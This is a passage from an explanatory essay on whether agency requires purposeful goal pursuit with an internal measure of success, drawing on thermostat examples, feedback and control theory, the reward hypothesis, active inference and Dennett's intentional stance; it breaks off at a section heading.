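# Agency as purposeful goal pursuit with an internal measure of success, and whether the definition fits artificial agents

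## What the definition says

In artificial intelligence and much of philosophy, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People, animals and robots are the usual examples. Because every working machine does something, most writers add a condition. The most common one is that an intelligent agent acts effectively and purposefully to achieve goals. Benthall and Clark (2025) trace this condition back decades in *Validity Is What You Need*.

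Many people who accept this hold something stronger. On their version an agent acts purposefully, adapts to its environment, needs an internal measure of success to do so, and can compute that measure only from its senses. That bundles four claims:

- The agent's behaviour is purposeful. It aims at some outcome, so that it changes when the outcome calls for something else.
- The agent adapts. When circumstances change, its behaviour changes in a way that serves the goal.
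- The agent contains a success measure, meaning anything that ranks results as better or worse for the goal.
- The agent computes this measure from what its sensors deliver, and has no other access to the results.

"Environment" means everything outside the boundary that somebody draws around the agent. The definition's claims are separable, so a person can agree that a system is purposeful and adaptive but deny that anything inside it ranks results.

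### The standard wordings

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. This definition doesn't mention goals, adaptation or a measure of success. It covers a clock, which perceives nothing, and a calculator's square-root function. Russell and Norvig accept both because they mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a line between agents and everything else. They introduce goals when they discuss design, and add in a footnote that the goals need not be inside the agent. The goals only describe the performance measure, the standard by which an outside observer judges the agent. *Introduction*, the first chapter of a later edition, is more demanding. It notes in passing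 that people expect computer agents to "adapt to change, and create and pursue goals".

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten existing definitions, found no general agreement, and wrote their own. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. The last condition excludes a payroll program, because its output normally doesn't affect its next input. The definition explicitly includes purpose but not adaptation. Their table of properties lists "adaptive" as another name for learning, which is optional.

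*Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) includes purpose and adaptation in its list of agent properties, but no way to rank results. Its agents are autonomous and communicate with other agents. They are also reactive, meaning they "respond in a timely fashion to changes", and pro-active, meaning they show goal-directed behaviour on their own initiative.

The entry on agency at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, defines it as "effectively acting with an environment to achieve one's goals". The entry brings in adaptation only as a contrast to "sphexishness", which means blindly running stored routines whether or not they work. The word comes from the sphex wasp, which is described in the later edition's version of *Intelligent Agents*. The wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves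 the caterpillar a few inches in the meantime, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times. "Effectively" suggests a standard of success, but the entry does not specify where that standard lies.

A wider sample gives much the same result. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven definitions from AI research. Five include a goal, an agenda, an objective or a task. None includes a success measure or uses the word "adapt", so adaptation has less support than purpose as part of the definition, although several well-known texts require it. Among the ten definitions that Franklin and Graesser collected, IBM's comes closest to including an internal measure. Its agent uses "some knowledge or representation of the user's goals", but this represents a goal rather than a measure of success, and the goal is the user's.

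Definitions from 2026 still differ. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists goals, along with memory, among the agent's parts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats the goal as a condition on a particular run and explicitly not as an internal component. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five components, including goal-directed behaviour and learning but not a success measure.

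People mostly infer that an agent has an internal measure of success. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, the opening chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, gives the plainest version of this inference, which is that an agent must have a definition of a solution to know when it has solved a task. This is hard to dispute for an agent that has to know when to stop. Saying the same of a device that never stops is a further claim, as is saying it of the square-root function, which does its job without any representation of what doing it well would be.

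### The loop, and what the senses leave out

Behind most of these definitions lies a loop. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent's sensors turn part of that state into an observation $o_t$. A policy $\pi$, the rule by which observations determine actions, takes the observations so far and yields an action:

$$a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The action and the old state together produce a new state, the sensors deliver a new observation, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and feedback, adds a reward: a number that serves as the success measure at each step. The agent learns a policy that makes the total reward over time as large as possible. Benthall and Clark give the equation, due to Richard Bellman, that expresses this aim:

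$$V(x) = \max_{a}\,\{F(x,a) + \beta\,V(T(x,a))\}$$

The value $V$ of a state $x$ is the highest total that any available action $a$ can bring, counting the immediate reward $F$ plus the value of the next state $T(x,a)$, discounted by the factor $\beta$ because it lies in the future. Benthall and Clark warn that this test of agency is looser than it looks, since there are many trivial ways to satisfy it. The equation also assumes that the agent knows the state, which agents seldom do.

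Agents rely on observations. Sensors can be noisy or broken, and *Agents*, a section from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, notes that the agent's information is often only that "sensor s appears to be producing value v". Even working sensors leave things out. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with only a local dirt sensor cannot tell whether the next square is dirty.

This gives the fourth claim a precise form. A success measure that the agent computes for itself is a function $m(o_1, \dots, o_t)$ of its observations (and of its past actions, which it can record). The outcome that its owner cares about is usually a function of states, $M(s_1, \dots, s_t)$. If two courses of events produce the same observations and actions, $m$ has the same value for both, even if their values of $M$ are far apart. Poole and Mackworth make the general point in *Agents Situated in Environments*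 that whatever does not affect an agent's inputs cannot affect its action.

The claim needs correcting because the senses supply only the inputs to the measure of success, not the measure itself. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a chess program that receives the observation that it has checkmated its opponent. The observation does not include that checkmate is good, so the program needs a standard from another source.

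### A thermostat, part by part

Four parts of a thermostat matter here. The sensor measures the temperature at one spot on one wall, and this reading is the observation. The set point is a stored number that somebody has dialled in, such as 20°C. The comparison checks whether the reading is below the set point, and the switch turns the heater on if it is and off if it is not. The heater, the room and the people in it all belong to the environment if the boundary is drawn around these four parts.

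The thermostat's whole policy is to turn the heater on if $o_t < 20$ and off otherwise. It uses only the latest observation, which makes the thermostat a standard example of a simple reflex agent, as *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out. The heater closes the feedback loop by warming the room, which raises the next reading.

The state of the environment includes the draught by the window and whether anyone feels cold, but the observation includes neither. If the afternoon sun falls on the sensor, it may read 22 while the far side of the room cools to 16, so the heater stays off. The reading is a sensory proxy, a quantity the agent can sense that stands in for an outcome it cannot sense.

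The thermostat's comparison could count as a success measure because it ranks readings, though very coarsely, as "too cold" or "not too cold". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rejects this as too little. It treats the set point as a minimal mandate, but holds that the thermostat falls short of the minimum for an agent because a bare comparison weighs nothing about the situation. Both sides describe the same four parts but disagree about how much a measure has to do.

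### Three meanings of "adapt"

A thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops at night has adapted in the sense of responding within a run, which changes its behaviour but not its policy.

Learning, as Franklin and Graesser use the word, changes an agent's policy. For example, an automated taxi brakes on a wet road, finds out how much a given brake pressure slows it down, and from then on brakes differently in the rain.

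A system can also change because the process that produces it adapts, through redesign or selection. *Discovering Agents* (2022) bases a definition of agency on this possibility. For example, if a heater changed so that the same switching had different effects, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning system is an agent during training, but the resulting policy generally is not one once engineers have frozen it.

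Whether a system is learning or only responding can depend on which part of it we examine. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat is adaptive if we look at its output, which changes with the temperature, but not if we look at its policy, because the same reading always produces the same action. Anyone who calls a system adaptive therefore has to specify what would count as not adapting.

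### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

People who want the success measure to be internal often call it intrinsic, and that word covers more than location.

An "internal" measure of success can be one located inside the agent, as the set point is located inside a thermostat's casing, or one that originates with the agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) draws this contrast by comparing a thermostat that pursues a temperature with a human being who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades. The set point is not internal in the second sense, because a person chose it. Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) accordingly list room temperature as the thermostat's "delegated goal".

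"Internal" can also mean valued for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Some game-playing programs earn reward for encountering things they failed to predict, whether or not this helps them win. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) calls such curiosity an intrinsic reward. The program pursues novelty as an end, but a programmer chose the reward, so it does not originate with the program. If an argument needs one of these senses and has evidence only for another, it will go wrong, and the mistake is easy to miss.

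### What gets in

Which systems count as agents depends on the meaning chosen. The table covers a thermostat, a bacterium, and a chess program whose code doesn't change while it plays.

| Requirement | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds within a run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns | No | Doubtful | No |
| Adapts by redesign or selection | Yes, through its makers | Yes, through natural selection | Yes, through its programmers |
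| Contains a success measure | Yes, if a bare comparison is enough | Depends on what in the cell would count as one | Yes, if it scores positions |
| Goal originates with it | No | Yes, if evolved drives count | No |

Franklin and Graesser count both the thermostat and the bacterium as agents, commenting that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They also distinguish evolved drives from goals that another agent has designed in. By that test, only the bacterium has an agenda that nobody gave it. One could object that natural selection gave the bacterium its agenda, but the same would then be true of humans.

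The chess program plans many moves ahead, but its column is almost the same as the thermostat's. The two differ most in what they can observe. The program can observe the whole board, so when it registers checkmate, there is checkmate, and computing success from observations introduces no error. When the sun shines on the thermostat's sensor, the sensor reads warmer than the room, so the thermostat can register success when the room is not at the target temperature.

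Intuition does not settle this. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that most people would refuse to call a thermostat a true agent because it merely reacts. That is probably right, though the paper offers it as an intuition, not a survey finding. But ruling out every system that merely reacts would exclude too much. *Agents and Devices* (2018) notes that the policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program, is also entirely reactive when it runs without searching ahead. It still plays at a high level, and "it wants to win" is by far the shortest description of what it does.

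For the thermostat, the same paper finds that "if it is below the command, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally simple. If nothing in the device favours one description over the other, its purpose may come from whoever describes it. Those who think purpose is a fact about the system have to say which fact, and they disagree on whether a goal installed by a designer or owner can ever be the system's own. Others, including the OpenAI researchers who define "agenticness" as a degree, doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. Even people who agree that an agent needs a success measure can disagree about where it sits, because the system can be defined to include the owner's hand on the dial or the factory that built the device. Wherever the measure sits, it works on readings, which may not closely follow what is happening in the room.

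## The case for an internal success measure

The argument for an internal measure starts from the idea that a purposeful system reaches its goal despite disturbances its designer could not foresee. A fixed list of actions can't achieve this because, for example, a heating schedule that works on a mild day fails on a cold one. What the system does must therefore depend on how far it is from the goal, so some part of it must register that distance. That part is a success measure because it also ranks results, with those nearer the goal counting as better.

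Engineers have turned parts of this argument into theorems. Other parts depend on how much one reads into the word "register".

### Purpose as negative feedback

The argument took its modern form during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and a goal.

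Wiener and Bigelow worked the idea out with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition that the object reaches in relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock does not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. They call feedback negative when the "margin of error" between the object and its goal controls what the object does.

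Their central claim is that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because reaching a goal takes some signal from the goal at some time. Yet they then describe purposeful behaviour without feedback. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that no nerve signal could correct the movement halfway, and an engineer can set a machine to hit a lamp although the machine is insensitive to light. The frog is easy to reconcile with the claim, since it saw the fly before it struck. The machine is harder to reconcile because it never receives a signal from the lamp. If its behaviour is purposeful, the person who aimed it registered that signal instead.

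The philosopher Taylor (1950) attacked the paper's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then a motionless object behaves whenever things move around it. He also found it hard to say what the goal of an inanimate process is without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A heating system holds a room at 20°C, but it also burns gas and wears out its valves. Calling the temperature the goal and the rest side effects may only reflect what people want from heating.

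In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. They described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism steered it instead of a driver. The example suggests an answer to Taylor. If the man swerves, the car swerves too, so an observer can find the goal by disturbing the system and watching which result it restores. Similarly, when somebody opens a window, the heating burns more gas to maintain the temperature, rather than letting the temperature drop to keep its gas consumption constant.

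However, this test is too broad, because feedback may be necessary for purpose but is not sufficient. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom wherever someone pushes it, and the force on it depends on its distance from the bottom. The philosopher Ernest Nagel accepted two marks of goal-directedness from cybernetics, the study of control that grew out of Wiener's work: the system can reach its goal from many starting points, and it compensates for disturbances on the way. Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that Nagel needed a further condition to exclude marbles, whose return follows from simple physical law. Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure.

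The biologist Ernst Mayr doubted that feedback was central to goal-directedness. In his view, which Okasha also sets out, feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. An evolved program makes the process goal-directed by starting it and encoding its endpoint. That would give an organism an internal goal without an internal measure of success. Nagel replied that the knee reflex also runs on a program, and few people would say that the reflex pursues a goal.

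Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and the other critics objected mainly to the word "teleological" and to the paper's black-box method, not to feedback itself. The method considers only a system's inputs and outputs, so it cannot show whether the system contains an internal measure of success. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007), which analyses feedback control in living things, describes an internal comparator, which calculates the difference between the system's state and the goal and sends an error signal that activates the correction. Without feedback, on this account, the controller could not detect whether it had succeeded.

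A stored standard also explains how behaviour can have a goal that is absent, a difficulty the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole has a goal, but there is no mouse to send it signals. Similarly, a thermostat in a cold house has no room at 20°C to detect, so the goal is present only as the set point. This is a better reason for placing a standard inside the system than any in the 1943 paper.

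### Heating a room

Some arithmetic shows how much feedback achieves. Suppose the indoor temperature settles at

$$T = T_{\text{out}} + 20u$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the outdoor temperature and $u$ is the heater's power, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). Somebody who expects 10°C outside can fix $u$ at 0.5 and get exactly 20°C indoors. If the outdoor temperature then drops to 0°C, the room drops to 10°C. The fixed setting passes the whole disturbance on.

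Now let the power depend on the shortfall, with $u = 20 - T$. (An ordinary thermostat is cruder, since it uses only the sign of the shortfall.) Substituting this into the equation gives

$$T = T_{\text{out}} + 20(20 - T), \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{T_{\text{out}} + 400}{21}$$

The room settles at 19.5°C when it is 10°C outside and at 19.05°C when it is 0°C. A ten-degree drop outdoors now cools the room by less than half a degree, and nobody had to predict the drop.

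The online essay *Feedback is central to agency* makes the same point about cars. Hard-coded turns are enough for a car on a precisely known route, but not for one that meets other vehicles whose positions weren't known in advance. A single indoor sensor also lets the controller respond to causes unrelated to the weather, such as an open window, a broken radiator or a room full of guests, because they all affect $T$.

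The controller could work without the term $20 - T$, which looks like a success measure. A technician could replace the formula with a table that lists a power for every reading, such as 0.5 for 19.5°C and 0.9 for 19.1°C. The heater would run in exactly the same way, though nothing in the table would compute a distance or rank two temperatures. So the calculation shows that the action has to vary with the distance from the goal, but not that the device needs a separate part to work the distance out. Anyone who thinks that the variation is enough can say that the table registers the distance, but this is a much thinner measure than most people have in mind when they say that an agent needs one.

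### The internal model principle

The room in the example never quite reaches 20°C because the rule runs the heater only when there is some error. At exactly 20°C, $u$ would be zero and the heater would be off. A stronger response, $u = K(20 - T)$, reduces the shortfall to $(20 - T_{\text{out}})/(1 + 20K)$, which gets smaller as $K$ grows but never reaches zero.

An integrator removes the remaining error. Instead of setting the power by the error, it changes the power by the error:

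$$\dot{u} = k(20 - T)$$

The power rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, so it can stay constant only when $T$ is exactly 20. The error is then zero, but the heater keeps running at the power that has built up, which is 0.5 when it is 10°C outside and 1 when it is 0°C. Suppose the controller adds 0.025 times the error to the power once an hour. If the heater starts from zero on a 10°C day, the room goes from 10°C to 15°C, then 17.5°C, then 18.75°C, with the error halving every hour.

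If the controller corrects too strongly, adding more than 0.1 times the error, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the swings grow until the heater reaches its limits. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought these swings closely resembled a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, in which a patient trying to lift a glass of water to his mouth swings it more and more widely until the water spills.

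In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle, which shows when this kind of feedback is necessary. It applies to linear systems whose laws do not change over time and which face disturbances of a known type, such as constant ones or steady oscillations. The controller must keep the system stable and drive the error to zero, even when the system's parameters differ slightly from their assumed values. Any controller that does this must use feedback of the regulated variable, which here is the indoor temperature, and must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. A constant disturbance $d$ obeys $\dot{d} = 0$, so the matching copy is an integrator.

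This theorem is the strongest support for an internal measure. It proves that, in systems that meet its assumptions, the action must depend on the distance from the goal. But it doesn't cover a controller that is allowed to miss by half a degree, or one whose builder knows every parameter exactly. It also applies to the temperature the sensor reports, so an integrator with a faulty sensor will reliably bring the room to the wrong temperature.

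### From an error to a reward

An error signal has a direction. If the target is 20°C, the error is +1 at 19°C, which means more heat is needed, and −1 at 21°C, which means less is needed. Reinforcement learning replaces the error with a reward, which has no direction. A natural reward for heating is $-(20 - T)^2$, which equals −1 at both temperatures. This reward measures how bad the result is, but the learner has to find out by trial whether to heat more or less.

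Q-learning, a standard method, does this with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, written as $\beta$ in the earlier Bellman equation. The expression in square brackets is again an error, the gap between what the step now appears to be worth and the old estimate. This feedback corrects the agent's policy, whereas the thermostat's feedback corrects only the temperature.

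In return, the designer gets a measure that can express trade-offs. Suppose fuel costs money, and the reward is $-(20 - T)^2 - 40u$. The best temperature is then 19°C, because below that a little more warmth is worth more than the fuel it takes, and above that it is worth less. Missing 20°C by a degree, which was a defect in the earlier controller, is optimal under this reward.

The reward is necessary only for learning, though. Once engineers freeze the policy, the system can run the heating for years without receiving another reward.

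### Which goals fit into a reward

Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume the reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can express any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives its usual wording, in which all goals and purposes amount to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". If the hypothesis is true, anything with a purpose behaves as though it were trying to increase a single number.

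Michael Bowling and three co-authors worked out the conditions for this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, published in 2023. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including gambles over outcomes. A reward that depends only on the current step can capture the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness. For any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
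- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence. Mixing A and B with the same third outcome, at the same odds, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by $\gamma$, so that $U(tA) - U(tB) = \gamma\,[U(A) - U(B)]$.

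The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility. The last one lets the value of a whole history be written as a sum of separate rewards. It is easy to violate. For example, a household that wants only one warm evening this week violates it. After a warm Monday, the household no longer cares whether Tuesday is warm or cold, but the axiom allows the difference in value between the two to shrink only by the usual discount.

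Abel and several other co-authors had already shown, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in 2021, that even small tasks can defeat a reward of this kind. "Markov" means that the reward depends only on the present state and action. A case of the sort they describe also arises with heating. Suppose a household wants the heating on either by day or by night, but not both and not neither, and the controller can tell only whether it is day or night. Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the total reward from heating by day, $D_{\text{off}}$ the total from not heating by day, and $N_{\text{on}}$ and $N_{\text{off}}$ the same for the night. Both acceptable policies have to come out best:

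- If $D_{\text{on}} + N_{\text{off}}$ is the highest total, it is at least $D_{\text{off}} + N_{\text{off}}$, so $D_{\text{on}} \ge D_{\text{off}}$.
- If $D_{\text{off}} + N_{\text{on}}$ is also the highest, it is at least $D_{\text{on}} + N_{\text{on}}$, so $D_{\text{off}} \ge D_{\text{on}}$.

Therefore $D_{\text{on}} = D_{\text{off}}$ and, by the same reasoning, $N_{\text{on}} = N_{\text{off}}$. All four policies then receive the same reward, including the two that the household rules out. A controller that stores what it did half a day ago avoids the problem, because its reward can depend on that record.

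*Three Dogmas* questions the axioms themselves. Completeness requires an agent to rank every pair of outcomes, but some philosophers think that happiness and justice have no common scale. The paper raises the same problem for comparing a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a standard version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $u$ is the utility of each sum in millions, the first choice implies $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$ and the second implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities fits both. These people's choices plainly have a purpose, even if one thinks they are making a mistake.

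Abel and colleagues would keep rewards, but they want researchers to know which goals they exclude when they write down a reward, and to be open to other ways of expressing goals, such as constraints or logical formulas. They criticize two habits of their field more strongly. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, so researchers cannot use such a model to determine which parts an agent must have. The field also tends to treat learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution, whereas Abel and colleagues recommend treating it as continual adaptation.

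These doubts count against the claim that every success measure is a single number that can be added up, but they do less to weaken the claim that a purposeful system needs some measure. Someone who cannot weigh happiness against justice can still tell a just verdict from an unjust one. That is enough for the feedback argument, which requires only that a result can count as closer to the goal or farther from it.

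### Preferred observations in place of reward

Active inference, a theory that comes from neuroscience, dispenses with reward. Its agent has a probability distribution over the observations it prefers. Lancelot Da Costa and three co-authors defend the theory as a general account of agency in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, a paper from 2024. In a common formulation, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy:

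$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}]$$

$C(o)$ is the preferred distribution, so the first term is small when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the state of the world.

For a thermostat, $C$ could be a bell curve around 20°C with spread $\sigma$. Then $-\ln C(o)$ equals $(o - 20)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which is the squared error again. In its preferences, the agent behaves like a reward maximiser whose reward is $\ln C(o)$, but $G$ also includes a term for information gain. A controller that minimises $G$ therefore has a reason to run a fan and mix the air simply because this may reveal that the far corner is colder than the wall with the sensor. A reward maximiser would do this only if it expected the knowledge to improve its later rewards.

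Active inference therefore keeps the success measure but changes its form. In this formulation the measure applies directly to observations, which suits the claim that an agent computes success from its senses. It is less clear whether anything in an organism stores the distribution $C$. Da Costa and his co-authors derive their description from general assumptions about how organisms interact with the world. If the description fits everything that meets those assumptions, then its fit to a particular organism is weak evidence that the organism has a part corresponding to $C$.

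### Control without an error signal

The feedback argument has a gap, because a controller can measure the disturbance instead of the result. Suppose somebody puts the controller's only sensor outdoors and sets $u = (20 - T_{\text{out}})/20$. The room then stays at exactly 20°C in any weather the heater has enough power for. Many real boilers adjust to the outdoor temperature in roughly this way. The controller's behaviour serves the goal and changes with circumstances, but nothing in the controller registers how far the room is from 20°C.

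This method, feedforward control, has the advantage that a controller with an outdoor sensor can act before the room cools at all. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, pointed out in the 1950s that a regulator driven by error can never be perfect, because some error has to occur before it acts.

It cannot correct for changes that the outdoor sensor does not detect. Suppose wear reduces the heater's strength by a fifth, so that $T = T_{\text{out}} + 16u$. The table gives the temperature the room settles at under each kind of control.

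| Control | 10°C outside | 0°C outside | 10°C outside, worn heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed power, $u = 0.5$ | 20°C | 10°C | 18°C |
| Outdoor sensor, $u = (20 - T_{\text{out}})/20$ | 20°C | 20°C | 18°C |
| Indoor sensor, $u = 20 - T$ | 19.5°C | 19.05°C | 19.4°C |
| Indoor sensor with integrator | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |

The outdoor sensor handles the worn heater no better than the fixed setting does. A designer who foresees a disturbance can build in the right response, so the device never has to register success. If nobody foresees the disturbance, the device can detect it only through its effect on the result. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for unforeseen disturbances, but someone with a looser definition of purpose, which requires coping only with foreseen ones, need not accept it.

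### A model is not a reward

Some well-known theorems show that successful agents need an internal model, but not that they need an internal measure of success.

Roger Conant and Ashby published the oldest of these in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, whose title states the result. They define a good regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by the outcome's entropy. They proved that the simplest regulator to reach the lowest possible entropy always gives the same response to the same state of the system. In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from states to responses, so a list of heater settings for different outdoor temperatures would qualify. A regulator can also reach the lowest possible entropy while producing a bad outcome, for example by holding a bedroom at a steady 5°C all winter.

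*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) takes up the older point that prediction, and ultimately control, should be neutral with respect to a goal. A model that predicts what will happen if the heater runs is as useful to someone who wants the room cold as to someone who wants it warm.

*General Agents Contain World Models*, by Jonathan Richens and three co-authors (2025), uses a much richer notion of a model. Its agents receive goals as instructions, such as to reach one state and then another, in a finite, fully observable environment. If an agent comes close enough to the best possible success rate on long instructions, anyone who has its policy can approximately recover the environment's transition probabilities.

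The method estimates probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a valve sticks 30% of the time, and the agent can pursue either of two goals over 100 attempts: that the valve sticks at most $k$ times, or that it sticks more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice switches when $k is near 30, which gives an estimate of the probability. Longer instructions, which cover more attempts, give better estimates. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, because they can succeed without knowing these probabilities.

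The goals in this theorem come from outside, and the agent must be good at whichever it receives, so the theorem gives no reason to think the agent has a reward of its own. Still, an agent told to warm the kitchen and then the bedroom has to act differently once the kitchen is warm. It must therefore respond to whether it has finished the first part of its task, which is a modest success measure. This conclusion rests on the feedback argument, not on the need for a world model.

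Even the need for a model may be weaker than it sounds. *Feedback is central to agency* gives the example of a tree, which regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when its water source moves, without running any internal search as far as anyone knows. In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo and his co-authors revisited Conant and Ashby's theorem because some artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They proved that whenever an agent performs a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as observations arrive. These beliefs can be trivial, which is how their theorem accommodates the artificial creatures. It applies more widely than the original, but the model is now something an observer imposes on the system from outside. If an observer can supply an agent's beliefs in this way, an observer may supply its goals too.

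## The view that purpose is ascribed by an observer

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a system has a goal whenever describing it as having that goal predicts or explains its behaviour well, even if nothing inside the system ranks results. On this view, the heater that runs from a stored table of power settings has the same goal as the controller that computes how far the temperature is from 20°C, because describing them as having that goal predicts their behaviour equally well.

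### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do.

The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and the thing's materials. Someone applying it to an old-fashioned thermostat calculates how far a strip of two metals will bend as it cools, and whether it will close an electrical contact. The design stance bases predictions on what the thing is for. A buyer who has never heard of the metal strip can predict that the heater will come on at 19°C, because thermostats are meant to work that way, but the prediction fails if the thermostat is broken. *Agents and Devices* quotes Dennett's description of the intentional stance, which treats the thing "as if it were a rational agent". Someone taking this stance says that the thermostat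 wants the room at 20°C, believes that it is at 19°C, and therefore turns on the heater.

The intentional stance makes a chess program much easier to predict, though it helps very little with a thermostat. Nobody can follow the program's electronics through a whole game, but a player who assumes that the program wants to win can predict many of its replies.

Dennett thought it a mistake to worry about whether a game-playing program really wants to win. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes his statement that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them explains and predicts behaviour. The paper concludes that being predictable in this way is necessary for really having beliefs, but that something else must supply a sufficient condition. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett went further and argued that being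 reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Some further fact, perhaps an internal measure of success, could settle which systems are really agents only if this stronger claim is false.

The same essay explains why a thermostat is a marginal case. Nothing in the comparison it makes is specific to temperature. The same parts, connected to a float and a valve, would keep the water in a tank at a certain level. But if engineers gave the thermostat more ways of sensing cold and more ways of dealing with it, such as ordering fuel, its inner workings would suit fewer other situations, and it would become less arbitrary to say that its goal concerns warmth.

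Rich Sutton (2016), in *The Definition of Intelligence*, brought Dennett's idea into reinforcement learning. He started from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and asked how anybody can tell that something has a goal. He answered that a system is goal-seeking if we understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. On this account, whether a device has a goal depends on how an observer relates to it. A householder does best to think of a thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does best to think about its parts. Sutton (2020) repeats the argument in *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*.

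Usefulness is a loose standard because it depends on the task. The householder wants to know how warm the room will be tonight, and the technician wants to know which part to replace. They could agree on every fact about the thermostat and still answer Sutton's question differently. Most formal work on ascription therefore specifies the task in advance, usually as predicting the system's actions.

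Animal research gives some support to the idea that purposeful behaviour doesn't need an internal goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites a finding that mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, by representing their progress through the task instead. However, a record of progress ranks some states as further along than others, so it is close to a measure of success. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the need for a stored representation of the goal than against the need for an internal measure of success.

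### Why Russell and Norvig judge agents from outside

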